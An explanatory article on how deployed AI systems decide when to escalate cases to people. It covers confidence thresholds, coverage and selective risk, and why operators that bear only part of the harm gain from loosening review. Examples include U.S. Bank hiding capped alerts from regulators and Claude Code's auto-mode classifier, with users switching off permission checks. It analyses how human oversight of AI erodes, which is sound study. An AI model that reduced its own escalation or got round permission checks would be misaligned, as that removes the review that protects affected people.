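# Operator incentives to lower escalation thresholds in deployed AI systems

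## How an AI system decides when to hand a case to a person

An insurer that uses AI to settle claims must decide which claims the software may settle alone and which ones a clerk must see. Allianz uses AI for simple, high-volume claims. The customer uploads an invoice, text recognition software extracts the contents, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the case goes to a human expert. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a company account of its AI rules, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed without a person, and simple ones were paid within hours. Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the American insurer's annual report for 2025, states that the company's claims bot handled roughly 55% of claims automatically at the end of that year. Claims go to human staff if the bot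 has no authority to settle them or if they raise concerns.

Banks that read invoices by machine and hospitals that sort requests for treatment can use the same design. The operator is the organisation that runs the system in its own business or service (EU law calls it the deployer). It pays for the people who handle the cases the system doesn't, so the rule for which cases go to people affects its budget as well as its customers.

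### The score and the threshold

Whether a case goes to a person usually depends on a confidence score, a number attached to each of the system's decisions. A higher score is meant to indicate that the decision is more likely to be right. The confidence threshold is the lowest score at which the system acts without a person. With a threshold of 0.95, the system settles a claim scored 0.97 and sends a claim scored 0.91 to a clerk.

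*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for a family of models that pick one answer from a list of options. The model gives each option a probability. The application takes the most probable option if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise defers. The rule is separate from the model, so an operator can change how much the system does alone without retraining the model.

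An AI system can hand off cases for reasons other than low confidence. Lemonade's bot also has limits on what it may settle, and an operator can reserve some decisions for people. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a set of AI agents that process simple claims after natural disasters and recommend an outcome. A claims professional makes every payout decision, however confident the system is.

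"Lowering the threshold" here means that the system needs less confidence to act alone, so fewer cases reach a person. "Loosening" covers both this and any change to the surrounding rules with the same effect, such as a higher limit on the claims a bot may settle.

Some papers set the threshold on uncertainty instead of confidence. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) accepts an answer when its uncertainty score is at or below the threshold. It uses the largest threshold that keeps errors within a set limit, because that threshold accepts the most answers. If uncertainty is one minus confidence, lowering a confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 is the same as raising an uncertainty threshold from 0.05 to 0.20.

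### Escalation and abstention

Escalation means passing a case to a person who decides it or approves the action. Abstention means the system gives no answer, whether or not a person then takes the case. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" and ends the conversation has abstained without escalating.

Research papers often use "abstain" or "reject" both for a model choosing "I don't know" and for deferral below a threshold, but the two can arise differently. GLiDE can treat "I don't know" as another answer option, and Allahyar and colleagues train the model to choose it when its knowledge is insufficient. With a threshold, a rule outside the model defers the case after the model has produced its probabilities. An application can use both, accepting "I don't know" when the model selects it and escalating any other answer whose score is too low.

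An operator can move an escalation threshold by changing a setting, but how readily a model picks "I don't know" depends on its training. Whoever writes the list of options can still leave that option out.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two fractions describe what a threshold does. Let N be the number of all cases, n(t) the number with a confidence score of at least t, and e(t) the number of those that the system gets wrong. Then:

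coverage(t) = n(t) / N

selective risk(t) = e(t) / n(t)

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles without escalating or abstaining. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both as averages over the whole population of cases, which on a finite sample become the share and error rate described above. If every case below the threshold goes to a person, the share needing review is one minus coverage.

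Selective risk leaves out every case below the threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a prediction that the system has accepted. It is easy to confuse with these errors as a share of all cases, which equals coverage times selective risk. That share is smaller than selective risk unless coverage is 100% or there are no errors. If a system handles 62% of cases alone and gets 5% of those wrong, its selective risk is 5%, but the errors make up about 3% of all cases. Both figures are correct, so a reader of an operator's report needs to know which one it gives.

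"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that return a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) explain that 90% coverage means the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. Coverage in this sense does not measure how many cases a person sees.

### Ten thousand claims

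Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and its system scores each one. The figures in this table are invented. An error is a claim the system would decide wrongly if it acted alone. The last three columns show the result of setting the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Confidence score | Claims in the band | Wrong in the band | Coverage | Total errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
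| 0.99 and above | 5,000 | 25 (0.5%) | 50% | 25 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 70% | 85 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 80% | 155 | 1.9% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 90% | 305 | 3.4% |
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 100% | 655 | 6.6% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the system settles 7,000 claims, 85 of them wrongly, and sends the other 3,000 to clerks. At 0.80, it settles 9,000, with 305 errors, and sends 1,000 to clerks. Lowering the threshold cuts the insurer's review work by two thirds and raises selective risk from 1.2% to 3.4%.

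A rise of about two percentage points sounds modest. But the average spreads the new errors over the 5,000 very easy claims at the top, which the system would have settled under either setting. The claims that the change actually affects look much worse. For a move from a higher threshold t to a lower threshold s, their error rate is:

error rate of the added cases = (e(s) − e(t)) / (n(s) − n(t))

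Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 2,000 automatically decided claims and 220 errors, an error rate of 11% among the added claims. Among the last 1,000, which scored between 0.80 and 0.90, the rate is 15%. An insurer that reports only the 3.4% figure is being accurate, but readers cannot work out these higher rates from it.

Real systems show the same pattern. Allahyar and colleagues report the accuracy of one version of GLiDE at several thresholds, on a sample from a public leaderboard of decision models. At 0.9 the model keeps 56.0% of answers, and 97.4% of those are right. At 0.8 it keeps 67.9%, with 95.0% right, and at 0.7 it keeps 76.1%, with 92.0% right. The paper does not give error rates for the answers added at each step, but they can be calculated from these figures. About 16% of the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 are wrong, as are about a third of those between 0.7 and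 0.8. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that last error rate, because they would see only a fall from 95% to 92%.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated when it agrees with how often the system is right, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, writes the condition as follows, where c is any value of the score:

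P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Among many claims scored 0.90, a calibrated system gets about one in ten wrong, but nobody can tell from the score which ones.

The invented insurer's system is calibrated, as far as its score bands can show. Claims scored between 0.80 and 0.90 should be wrong 10% to 20% of the time, and 15% of them are. The scores therefore predicted the extra errors at the lower threshold, and the insurer accepted those errors when it moved the threshold.

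A score must rank right answers above wrong ones to be useful for sorting cases, and calibration alone does not ensure that it does. A system that is right 81% of the time could give every answer a score of 0.81 and be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would then let through either all the answers or none.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows that a well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A small language model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension, and got 81% right. The paper compared eight ways of scoring these answers, one of which was to ask the model to rate its own. Those ratings had one of the lowest calibration errors, an average gap of 0.07 between score and accuracy, but they took only eight distinct values, and no threshold on them reached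 90% accuracy. The best method, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state, had a calibration error three times as large, at 0.22, but could automate 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy.

That classifier's poor calibration was also easy to fix. Alves and Vermeersch rescaled its scores with a standard correction, which cut the gap to 0.006. The correction did not change the order of the answers, so it could not have fixed a score that ranks them badly.

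The number on a threshold therefore means little by itself. Before the correction, the classifier's scores were far too low, so it reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of only 0.53. GLiDE needed a threshold of 0.8 to reach the same accuracy, and it keeps 68% of cases at that threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) reports a model tested on hospital records that keeps only 3% of cases at 0.8, with 93% accuracy. That model was right on just 35% of all cases, so few of its predictions scored highly.

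Even the definition of the confidence score varies between products. Brom compares two commercial-style decision models, Laya and Jev. Laya returns the probability of the top option and a second number measuring how spread out the probabilities are. Jev rescales the top probability, p, to a confidence of (kp − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, a top probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90. An operator that swapped one model for the other and kept its threshold at 0.95 would change how many cases reach a person without deciding to.

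Coverage and selective risk, measured on the operator's own cases, avoid this problem.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For the 10,000 claims, risk rises from 0.5% when the system settles half of them to 6.6% when it settles them all. The curve gets steeper as coverage increases because the added claims are ones the system is less certain about.

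*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), which credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), distinguishes two ways of picking a point on it: setting the highest tolerable risk and maximizing coverage, or setting the lowest acceptable coverage and minimizing risk. Among the thresholds in the table, a 2% limit on risk would lead the insurer to choose 0.90, which gives 80% coverage. Requiring 90% coverage would lead it to choose 0.80, which results in a 3.4% error rate.

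The underlying idea, which researchers call the reject option, is older than modern AI. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to Chow's work in 1957, though later authors usually cite his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Work on neural networks before *SelectiveNet* derived the threshold from penalties that the user had to assign to wrong answers and to refusals.

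In a 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. They argued that meaningful penalties are often hard to set, such as the penalty for a self-driving system handing control back to the driver. In their method, the user instead sets a target error rate and a small permitted chance of exceeding it, and an algorithm uses labelled examples to find a threshold that meets both. The score only has to rank the cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the system answered 79% of the test pictures with a 1% error target and 96% with a 5% target.

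An AI system that better ranks its cases by how likely it is to be wrong needs less human review to reach the same accuracy, but ordinary accuracy figures don't measure this ability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule that either accepted each finished audit or sent it to human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% for the agent and its reviewers together, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was better at identifying its own mistakes.

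Someone has to decide how much error is tolerable, whichever method is used to find the threshold. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Singapore bank OCBC that extracts fields such as amounts and account numbers from financial documents and approves them without review when a score is high enough. The operator chooses the error budget, and the method sets the threshold to meet it. On three public collections of documents, the system approved 49% to 72% of fields when at most 10% of approved fields were allowed to be wrong. Jin and colleagues also write that a single wrongly approved value is a critical financial and compliance error, which seems inconsistent with a 10% error budget for the headline result.

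## Why loosening the threshold pays the operator

The harm from a wrong decision, the cost of a review, and the reviewers' error rate determine whether a 10% error budget is too generous and which threshold is best for everyone affected. The best threshold for the operator is usually lower, because the operator pays for every review but bears only part of the harm from errors.

### The break-even rule

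Suppose a calibrated system has confidence p in its decision on a case. Let L be the loss if the decision is wrong, c the cost of a review, and e the reviewers' error rate. If the system acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Escalating the case costs c, plus an expected loss of eL because the reviewer may also be wrong. Acting alone costs no more than escalating when:

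(1 − p)L ≤ c + eL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the break-even rule:

p ≥ 1 − e − c/L

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison and describes it as standard in deferral research.

Suppose the invented insurer with 10,000 claims pays $4 for each clerk's review, a wrong decision does $100 of harm, and clerks get 2% of claims wrong. The break-even threshold is then 1 − 0.02 − 0.04, or 0.94. A claim scored 0.90 is worth a clerk's review, but one scored 0.96 isn't.

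Now suppose the insurer bears only 20% of the harm and the rest falls on customers and other people. Call the insurer's share s. An error costs the insurer sL, whether the software or a clerk makes it, so the insurer's own rule is:

p ≥ 1 − e − c/(sL)

Each error now costs the insurer $20, and its best threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.20, or 0.78.

The table shows the effect of automating each band of claims instead of sending it to clerks. Extra errors are the system's errors minus those the clerks would have made.

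| Confidence score | Review saved | Extra errors | Harm from extra errors | Net effect for everyone | Net effect for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.99 | $8,000 | 20 | $2,000 | +$6,000 | +$7,600 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | $4,000 | 50 | $5,000 | −$1,000 | +$3,000 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | $4,000 | 130 | $13,000 | −$9,000 | +$1,400 |
| Below 0.80 | $4,000 | 330 | $33,000 | −$29,000 | −$2,600 |

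The insurer gains by lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the change makes people worse off overall. It avoids 2,000 reviews, which would have cost $8,000. The system gets 220 of those claims wrong, whereas clerks would have got 40 wrong, and the 180 additional errors do $18,000 of harm. The insurer bears $3,600 of that harm and comes out $4,400 ahead, while everyone else bears the remaining $14,400.

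Nobody at the insurer has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. A manager who compares the review budget with the error costs recorded in the company's accounts will find that the lower threshold is cheaper.

The incentive has a limit, since automating every claim below 0.80 would cost the insurer more than it saved. How far the operator's threshold falls below the best one for everyone is given by:

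gap = (c/L) × (1/s − 1)

The reviewers' error rate cancels out of this formula. The gap is 0.16 for the invented insurer and would disappear if reviews were free or the insurer bore the whole loss. If it bore half the loss, its best threshold would be 0.90. If it bore only about 4%, its best threshold would be zero, and it would save money by never escalating.

Singh and colleagues calculate the highest review cost at which deferring cases still pays, by dividing the error costs that deferral avoids by the share of cases deferred. For the claims scored between 0.80 and 0.90, each review prevents an average of $13 of harm, of which the insurer would have borne $2.60. At $4, a review costs less than the total harm it prevents, but the insurer loses an average of $1.40 on it.

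### How much of the loss the operator bears

An operator bears part of the loss from an error when it pays refunds, handles complaints, loses customers or pays damages. That share, s, varies by type of error, so a single value of s is an average. An insurer that pays a claim it should have refused loses the money. If it wrongly refuses a claim and the customer never appeals, it keeps the money, so its share of that loss is negative. Sending such a claim to a clerk would cost the insurer the clerk's time and the payout.

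*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a more general version of the argument. In its model, each company chooses how much effort to put into verifying AI output and bears a fraction of the harm from bad output it misses. If that fraction is below one, companies verify less than a planner who counted all the harm would choose. The paper predicts that the fraction will approach zero where liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or harm is diffuse and slow to appear. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has a related result about how much AI firms deploy. When part of the loss from a security breach falls on outsiders, a firm in that model deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

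*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a different model, in which AI agents divert some of their capacity to chasing a proxy score. Owners can reduce this by paying for verification, such as hidden software tests, and they do not necessarily buy too little of it. Without a risk common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would even raise welfare. Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification would also raise welfare, so the finding is not a general case for checking less. But it does mean that underspending on review needs a specific cause, which in the break-even rule is harm to other people. An operator that bears the full loss has no reason to set the threshold too low, and one that suffers more from an error than the victims do, perhaps through bad publicity, would set it too high.

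Fines could close the gap in principle. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that a company's best level of verification matches society's when the expected fine for a defect equals the damage it does. The proof assumes the fine is the company's only cost from a defect, but the invented insurer already bears $20 of each $100 error, so it would need an expected fine of $80. If a regulator caught one wrong decision in ten, each fine would have to be $800. The result no longer holds as stated if staff also earn a bonus that depends on how much they verify. Limited liability or poorly measured damage also makes the right fine harder to apply.

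### When loosening is justified

Some changes lower the best threshold for everyone. If a wrong decision did $50 of harm instead of $100, the insurer's break-even threshold would fall from 0.94 to 0.90. It would also fall to 0.90 if a review cost $8 instead of $4, for example because the insurer had to spend more to keep clerks attentive. If clerks got 8% of claims wrong instead of 2%, it would fall to 0.88.

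If a better model's scores are calibrated, the break-even threshold stays the same, because p already accounts for the improvement. More cases now score above 0.94, so coverage rises even if the operator leaves the threshold alone. Lowering the threshold as well counts the improvement twice, unless the scores understate the model's accuracy, as the uncorrected scores of Alves and Vermeersch's classifier did.

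Yu and colleagues tested how error costs and reviewer quality affect the amount of review worth doing. A classifier used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon, on a given day. The test covered 1,208 days in the August to November migration seasons from 2015 onward, and the classifier was right on 92.7% of them. The main scenario set the cost of a review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. These costs are illustrative and don't come from the river's managers.

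A miss costs so much more than a false alarm that no single confidence threshold suits both kinds of prediction. With perfect reviewers, the system should act alone on a prediction of "safe" only if it is at least 99% confident, but 67% is enough for a prediction of "too warm".

Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500. The share of days that their method escalated rose from 1.7% to 44.0%, where it levelled off. When a miss cost 5, using reviewers cost slightly more than leaving every decision to the classifier, at 0.275 a day against 0.268. Using reviewers was 19% cheaper when a miss cost 10, and 78% cheaper when a miss cost 100.

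These results also show that an operator may have no incentive to use review when others bear most of the harm from misses. Suppose a miss costs 100 in total, and the operator bears the full cost of false alarms but only 5% of the harm from misses. Each miss then costs the operator 5. At that cost, this method of review isn't worthwhile for the operator, even though the same reviews would cut the total cost to everyone by more than three quarters.

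The 78% saving overstates the benefit of review because it compares the method with a classifier that treats misses and false alarms alike. A fully automatic policy that accounted for the difference cost 0.596 a day, only slightly more than the method, which cost 0.567 and escalated 44.0% of days. A simpler confidence rule cost less than both, at 0.416 a day, and escalated 31.0% of days. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating misses as expensive, which an operator can do without hiring reviewers.

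To raise overall accuracy, reviewers also had to be right more often than the classifier on the escalated days, which required an accuracy of 93.05%. In simulations, reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, and reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, the method cost 1.994 a day if it assumed they were perfect. Accounting for their real accuracy lowered the cost to 1.563 and the escalated share from 44.0% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy was still just 84.2%, and the automatic policy that took expensive misses into account cost far less. An operator with such reviewers would have a good argument for using them less.

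The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on easy and hard days. Real reviewers may well do worse on cases that are also hard for the system, so an operator that wants to know e should measure it on escalated cases.

### When reviewers are busy

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that the break-even rule's fixed price per case, c, is wrong for an operator with a fixed team of reviewers. A case sent to a busy team has to wait, and it lengthens the wait for cases that arrive later. Escalation therefore has a delay cost, d, which depends on the backlog.

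In their model, cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and a manager either automates the case or adds it to the queue. The best policy escalates a case when the expected cost of automating it is at least c + d. In the notation used above, the confidence threshold becomes:

1 − e − (c + d)/L

Wang and Rachev set e to zero because they assume reviewers are never wrong. If the insurer's clerks fell behind and each additional claim caused $6 in delay costs, the threshold for everyone together would fall from 0.94 to 0.88.

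The delay cost never falls as the queue grows, so the best policy automates more as the backlog builds. Wang and Rachev therefore advise managers to lower the confidence threshold when the queue lengthens. They call a fixed threshold dangerous because one that suits an idle team can overwhelm a busy one. If the model becomes less reliable, the best policy escalates more, provided the added risk of error outweighs the added crowding.

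Adjusting the threshold can only help up to a point. If an organisation's safety standard rules out automating cases above a certain level of risk, those cases must go to people. Wang and Rachev calculate how many such cases arrive per hour on average, allowing for periods when the model is unreliable, and compare this with how many the team can handle. If more arrive than the team can handle, either the backlog grows without limit or the operator breaks its safety standard. If an insurer had to send 3,000 claims a month to clerks who could review only 2,500, the backlog would grow by 500 claims every month. The insurer would have to hire more clerks or accept fewer claims.

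Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation service that received 10 items a minute and had five reviewers, each able to handle 1.2 items a minute. They give the team's capacity as 7.5 items a minute, but five reviewers at that rate could handle only 6. The best policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold and reduced severe errors from 40.85% to 2.54%. Nearly all of the saving came from responding to the backlog. A policy that did this but ignored changes in the model's reliability cost only slightly more than the best one, although it made almost twice as many severe errors.

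The comparison with a fixed threshold is hard to trust. The paper attributes the fixed policy's poor result partly to massive queues, yet it reports an average queue of 0.22 items for that policy. The reviewers must have been idle much of the time, so a fixed threshold that sent them more work might have done much better.

A backlog is a legitimate reason to loosen a threshold temporarily, since people waiting for a decision suffer from the delay too. But Wang and Rachev treat the number of reviewers as fixed, though in practice the operator chooses it. An operator that hires too few reviewers will have a backlog, and following the policy will then mean automating more. The model also weighs errors by the liability, penalties and reputational damage they bring the operator. Harm to anyone else matters only through the safety standard, which the operator sets for itself.

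### U.S. Bank

For years, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, based the number of cases it reviewed on the size of its staff. The evidence about its motives is unusually good because its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York as accurate in a 2018 agreement that deferred the company's prosecution.

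American banks must report a transaction if they have reason to suspect it involves crime. U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace, which included a tool that scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank also ran 22 rules, known as queries, that searched for signs of suspicious activity. The tool and the queries both produced alerts for investigators, who normally did not examine transactions without one.

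Unlike with confidence scores, a high score meant that a transaction needed attention. Lowering this threshold would have increased review, so for the bank, loosening meant keeping it high.

At the vendor's suggestion, the bank set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, whatever the level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, a count that may include duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

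For much of this period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. Internal documents from as early as 2005 described the alert limits as increasingly dependent on staffing. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the reporting rules, concluded in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank kept the limits because they allowed it to employ fewer people.

The bank also knew roughly what it was missing. From at least 2007, staff sampled alerts just below the cut-offs for several queries and asked investigators to examine them. This measured the error rate among the cases a threshold change would affect. In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such items had led to a report. The memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. The memo also describes the staff as "stretched dangerously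 thin".

Later results were worse, and in November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that rates for four queries had averaged between 30% and 80% over the previous year. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says the tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and as many as 80%. Staff on the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

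In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the meeting minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found below the thresholds would eventually move above them and be reviewed anyway. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had done so. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who prepared the minutes left that out, partly because he knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them and would disapprove.

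A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly limit on scored alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, but chose them to reproduce the old limit of 500. The number of alerts stayed between 380 and 610 a month. The bank could now point to a threshold on a risk score, although its staff size still determined that threshold.

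Bank officials hid the practice from the OCC, whose examiner had warned them against fitting the monitoring programme to the bank's resources. The bank gave the OCC some documents showing alert targets and test results, but did not disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when asked how it managed alerts. The chief compliance officer told new managers that the OCC already knew, and removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The former head of the programme described it to a senior colleague as "smoke and mirrors".

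In 2014, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of the restrictions. The bank later re-examined six months of transactions under better monitoring, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports covering about $719 million in transactions. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests. Those tests had sampled only a few queries, just below their cut-offs, while the re-examination covered much more, including Western Union transfers the bank had failed to monitor. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million in transactions, to the suppression of alerts.

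U.S. Bancorp (2018) announced that it would pay $613 million in total. Of this, $453 million went to the Treasury through the U.S. Attorney's Office, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve (Sweet, 2018, *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges*). The penalties also covered other failings, including not reporting a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business, so it is unclear how much was for the alert caps alone.

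The break-even rule fits this history well. The bank pays its investigators' salaries, while almost all the harm from unreported money laundering falls on people outside the bank. Until a regulator intervened, the bank's share of the loss was close to zero. Fines eventually raised that share, but they came more than eight years after the December 2009 memo and several years after the bank had changed its practices.

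The case has limits as a precedent for AI. SearchSpace only chose which transactions people would examine, and the statement of facts does not describe it as AI. The case shows that an operator can respond to this incentive for years while measuring the damage in its own tests, but a single case that came to light through a regulator's investigation can't establish how often operators do so. Banks also have a legal duty to match their monitoring to risk, and examiners can demand their records. An AI operator without those constraints would find it easier to do the same thing, and might not be breaking any law.

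### Public records of threshold settings

A good test of whether AI operators loosen thresholds over time would need a record of their settings, and such records are rare. London's Metropolitan Police publish one for live facial recognition. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold, watchlist size, and number of alerts and false alerts for each deployment. The threshold was 0.64 at every deployment listed from 6 January to 7 September 2026. A separate disclosure by the force refers to similar records going back to 2020.

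According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, no law or formal policy requires a particular threshold, and South Wales Police usually use 0.62. Tests at lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 produced more false matches, which affected Black people more often than others. The article also reports a suggestion that police could use a lower threshold in an emergency such as a terrorist attack.

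However, this record is a poor test of the incentive to reduce review. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) explains that the system alerts an officer when a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, and the officer decides whether to approach the person. A lower threshold would therefore give officers more work. Garbett, a London Assembly member who wants the police to stop using the technology, counts three deployments in 2020 and 231 in 2025, so its use can grow greatly whatever happens to the threshold.

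There seems to be no comparable public record for a system that decides cases alone. Allianz and Lemonade publish the share of claims they automate, but that share could rise because the software improved or because the insurer accepted more errors. To distinguish these causes, readers would need the threshold and the error rate among automated claims for each year.

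## Who controls the threshold

The break-even rule treats the operator as a single decision-maker, but other people can also change the threshold. At U.S. Bank, the software vendor suggested a fixed monthly number of alerts. An employee who works with an AI agent can often adjust the threshold through a setting.

| | How they move the threshold | What they see | What they pay | What they answer for |
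|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, default settings, new versions | Test results and usage across many customers, but few of the consequences | Lost sales if the system asks for help too often or fails too publicly | The product's design and instructions |
| Operator | Configuration, and the number of reviewers it hires | Its own cases, review costs and complaints | Every review, and part of the harm from errors | Decisions made in its name |
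| Individual user | Permission settings | One request at a time, often in the middle of other work | Their own time and attention | Their work, usually to an employer |
| Regulator | Rules, inspections and fines | What operators disclose and inspectors find | Neither the reviews nor the errors | Public safety and rights |

None of the four automatically learns how often the system is wrong on the cases a change would affect. An operator can find out by sampling those cases, as U.S. Bank did until 2012.

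### Defaults and training

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time, its default settings required the user to approve each action. These permission checks depend on the type of action rather than a confidence score, but like an escalation threshold, they determine what the agent may do without human approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for the company's main individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier checks each action instead of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.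 The change counts as loosening the threshold because more actions go ahead without a person approving them, although the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests.

Operators can override the provider's default. Company administrators can fix one mode for all their staff or turn auto mode off, and the new default did not affect teams that had already fixed theirs. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used the same controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic at first kept auto mode optional for its largest business customers, but planned to make it their default too after emailing administrators. Administrators who ignored the email would end up with less human review without choosing it.

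Approvals take up users' time rather than Anthropic's, but a tool that keeps interrupting people is harder to sell. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for merging. Programmers who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, so the mode may account for only part of the difference. Anthropic also has reasons to be cautious, since an agent that wiped a customer's database would damage the company's reputation. Anthropic now pays to run the classifier, which it used to charge users for.

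Training is a less visible way to move a threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. According to a summary of the study on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, the agent paused to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Those pauses are a form of escalation, and they depend mainly on how the provider trained the model. A new version could pause half as often without any change to the operator's settings.

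### Users who stop approving each step

Anthropic's study also tracked how people changed their own settings, using data on those who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval, where the agent takes every action without asking. Among experienced users, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

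Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (text instructions that control a computer) without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

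Many of these rules permit more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command outright, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, and that code can start any other command, so a rule that allows all Python commands allows nearly everything, even if the programmer who wrote it may have meant it to be narrow. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed the agent to do almost anything.

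Whether this is drift or earned trust matters, because only earned trust is a good reason to review less. Anthropic leans towards earned trust as the explanation. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the phrase "a steady accumulation of trust". On this reading, experienced users stop approving each step because they have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong.

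The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for that reading than it first appears. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so the rate should rise even if people pay less attention. The increase is also small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

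The experienced users are also unusual. The study's top group had at least 750 sessions, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached that number by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who dislike handing work to an agent would rarely do that. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore come from who keeps using the product rather than from changes in attitude. Anthropic also suggests that some users may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning but taken a while to change the default.

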